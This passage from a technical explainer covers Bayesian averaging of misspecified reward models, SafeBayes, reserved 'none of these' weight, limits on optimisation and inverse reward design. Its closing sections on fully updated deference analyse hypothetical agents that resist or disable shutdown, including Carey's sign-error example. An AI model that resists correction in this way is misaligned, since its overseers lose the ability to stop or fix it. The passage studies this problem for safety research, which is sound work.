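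For two linear regressions that assume the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, they derived how much the logarithm of the ratio of the models' probabilities varies between samples:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12})=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma_*^4}{2\sigma^4}\,\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_*^2$ is the true noise variance, $\mu_j$ is model $j$'s best approximation to the true means, and $H_j$ is the matrix that turns the data into the model's fitted values. The weights vary most when the models approximate the truth in very different ways or when each is flexible in directions the other is not. Underestimating the noise makes both effects larger. The size of the models' errors does not appear in the formula, but models that are very wrong can differ more from each other.

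Stable weights are only weak reassurance, because they can also settle on a bad candidate.

### Confidence in the wrong model

More data can even move the weight towards worse models, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In their main experiment, the outcome depended weakly on four variables:

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\varepsilon.$$

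In a randomly chosen half of the observations, the variables and the outcome were set to exactly zero. The candidates were linear regressions on the first $p$ variables, with $p$ from 0 to 50. All assumed the same amount of noise at every point, which was false because half of the points had none. Still, the regression on four variables could represent the true relationship exactly.

Bayesian averaging performed very well when the noise was constant. With the exact zeros in the data, it put its weight on much larger models, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with far more data, and needed even more when the candidate models included up to 100 variables.

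This happens because a mixture of bad models can have a good log score, which is also how Grünwald and de Heide explained stacking's wiggly curve. Here the wrong regressions agree near zero, where half the observations lie, so their average forecast has less spread there than any single candidate's forecast can have. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where a mixture scores better than the best candidate in this way.

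Hypercompression is a useful warning that none of the candidates generated the labels. If one candidate did generate them, the probability that any forecast made in advance beats it by $K$ nats or more is at most $e^{-K}$. In one run of the experiment, the Bayesian forecast was more than 30 nats ahead of the best candidate after about 90 observations. In the earlier example with reward models A and B, an almost equal mixture had a log loss about 0.010 lower than A's. If this difference held on 5,000 new comparisons, the mixture would lead A by 50 nats and B by 60, which would again rule out both as the source of the labels. But this test can't identify the missing model either.

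### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With $\eta=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with $\eta=0$ the data have no effect. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a range of powers. For each power, it predicts every observation from the earlier ones and sums the expected log loss of a single parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior. Scoring the averaged forecast instead would favour powers close to 1, because hypercompression improves that forecast's score.

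In a simpler version of the experiment with polynomials, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations with the exact zeros as without them to reach the same accuracy, which is a good result because half of the observations contained little information. When the noise assumption was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary averaging. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the approach to logistic regression, which includes Bradley–Terry models with fixed features.

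To see how the power $\eta$ affects the weights, suppose that A leads B by 10 nats after 5,000 comparisons. With equal priors, A's weight is $1/(1+e^{-10\eta})$. Suppose also that both models overrate a padded answer that is really 1 point worse than a concise one. A scores the padded answer 2 points higher than the concise one, and B scores it 1 point higher.

| Power $\eta$ | Weight on A after 5,000 comparisons | Weight on A after 50,000 comparisons | Padded answer's lead in the combined reward after 5,000 comparisons |
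|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The correct value in the last column is −1, but every weighted average of the two models lies between 1 and 2. A fixed power also only delays the concentration of the weights. With ten times as many comparisons, a power of 0.1 gives the same weights as ordinary Bayesian inference did with the original number.

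The remedy worked in the regression experiment because the candidate set contained the right regression line and only the noise assumption was wrong. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen treat the power mostly as a diagnostic when the aim is to understand the data. A chosen power well below 1 indicates that the model is wrong and may need changing.

### Adding candidates and reserving weight

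A developer who suspects that a model is missing can enlarge the candidate set. Retraining the same network with new seeds will mostly repeat its errors, so it is better to add different kinds of candidates, such as a reward model that takes the annotator as an input or a program that checks calculations. The developer can decide what to try by looking at the slices of data on which the current candidates fail.

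Oelrich and colleagues' formula implies that exponential weights are less stable when the models in the set differ more. Grünwald and van Ommen's results with 100 variables are another reason not to assume that a larger set is safer. Stacking or a logistic regression on the reward differences suits a varied set better than exponential weights do, but the set will still contain only the kinds of reward that somebody thought to include.

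Another idea is to reserve some prior weight, say 10%, for "none of these". Bayes' rule can update this weight only if the option assigns a probability to each choice; otherwise the weight stays where the developer set it. If the option predicts 50% every time, its log loss is about 0.13 nats per comparison higher than A's. After 100 comparisons against A alone, its weight drops from 10% to about two in ten million, even if A is badly wrong about the responses that optimisation will produce. An option that predicts well enough to keep its weight is effectively another candidate model.

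The policy also needs a reward for this option. If "none of these" gives every response the same reward $c$, the combined reward is

$$R=0.9\sum_j w_jr_j+0.1\,c.$$

The constant doesn't affect the best policy, and the factor of 0.9 has the same effect as an 11% higher KL penalty. Lowering the reward for unfamiliar responses would change the policy more, but the developer would have to define "unfamiliar" and choose how much to lower the reward. The reserved weight then reflects how cautious the developer wants to be, and an audit can guide that choice better than Bayes' rule.

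### Limiting optimisation and asking again

Limiting optimisation helps even if nobody knows what is missing. Best-of-$n$ makes any type of response at most $n$ times as common as it was in the starting model, whatever the reward model gets wrong. With 16 samples, a failure that starts at one in 10,000 can rise to at most one in 625. A limit on the KL divergence from the starting model protects much less against rare failures. A policy can raise the same failure to 10% of its responses at a divergence of only 0.6 nats, whereas the divergence for best-of-16 is 1.8 nats. Either limit also prevents some real improvements, and neither helps with faults that are already common in the starting model.

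Further human comparisons of the current policy's responses provide new evidence, and the failed checks show which ones to collect. They should include some pairs on which all the candidates agree, as well as pairs on which they disagree, because shared errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Inverse reward design

A cautious agent can also be selective, avoiding only situations in which its reward may not apply. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function written by a designer as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

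$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[\,w^{*\mathsf T}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\,]\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ and $w^*$ are the weights in the written and intended rewards, $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\phi(\xi)$ gives the features of a path $\xi$. A designer is likely to write a given reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by the intended reward, and $\beta$ sets how reliably designers write such rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over intended rewards. Under equal priors, rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training remain equally plausible, even if they assign different values to everything absent from training.

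Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers per cell, and the written reward came from a regression on 1,000 examples of the known terrain types. The robot drew several reward functions from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

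Suppose a path across lava is 3 points better than a detour before counting the lava itself, and the sampled rewards for the lava are +2, 0 and −4. The lava path is ahead by about 2.3 points on average, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes it. The path is 1 point behind in the worst case, so a cautious robot that plans for that case takes the detour.

In the experiments, robots that took the written reward at face value entered the lava much more often than those using inverse reward design. Both groups did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to assign every cell to one of the known terrain types. The worst-case rule worked better when applied to each step than to the whole path. The zero point of the rewards also affected the results, as it does when cautious rules combine reward models.

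The robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect inverse reward design to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. The method therefore helps when the candidate rewards disagree about a new situation, but it can't correct an error they all share. The researchers expect that using the posterior to ask the designer further questions will be essential.

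### Fully updated deference

An agent that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it thinks an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.2 on average, while letting a person who knows the answer veto the action is worth 0.6. Once the agent believes it knows the answer, it expects to gain nothing by deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the researchers who first analysed this "off-switch game" also saw that an agent able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

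The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call a general version of this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an agent that believes people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. If a programmer reaches for the off switch while the agent is making blue paperclips, it learns that blue paperclips are probably wrong. Shutting down may be better than acting on another guess, because people would pursue their own goals after the shutdown. But the agent expects an even better result from resisting shutdown, finding out which of the three is right and producing it. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist from the start. People want none of the three, but the agent considers no other possibilities, so evidence can only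 move weight among them.

In a numerical example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 10% probability, a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at $2+52\theta$. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and $\theta=1$, so it takes the risky action and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the best possible gain of 2. An instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty agent treats it as information about $\theta$ and prefers to continue for either value. Hard-coding the agent to obey gives an expected value of 0.9, unless it can avoid the situations in which people could shut it down.

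Carey also discusses a proposed check in which the agent first follows human orders and then tests whether its model predicts them accurately. The agent would still resist correction if its model had an error that the check missed.

Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed the approach under criticism, replies that the paperclip example depends on a bad prior. An agent that starts with a broad prior should never become certain of something false, and while it remains uncertain it will act cautiously and ask permission. He adds that a prior that excludes people's exact values may still include a close alternative. If optimising that alternative gives people 99.9% of the value, they would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

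Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops learning when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people can currently state would end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that he and Russell mainly disagree about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Reward models support Yudkowsky's concern to the extent that they can reproduce annotators' mistakes with high confidence. Russell's 99.9% condition is also demanding, because it refers to the value after optimisation, and a reward with a tiny average error can still lead to a very bad policy.

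*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that lead an agent to accept updates, so that its deference doesn't depend on its uncertainty. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect.

An automated training pipeline can have a similar fault even if it isn't an agent. If it requests new labels only when it predicts they will change the weights, it will stop requesting them once one candidate has a weight of 0.9999, even if that candidate is wrong. To prevent this, the developer can set in advance how many responses people will audit each round, regardless of the weights.
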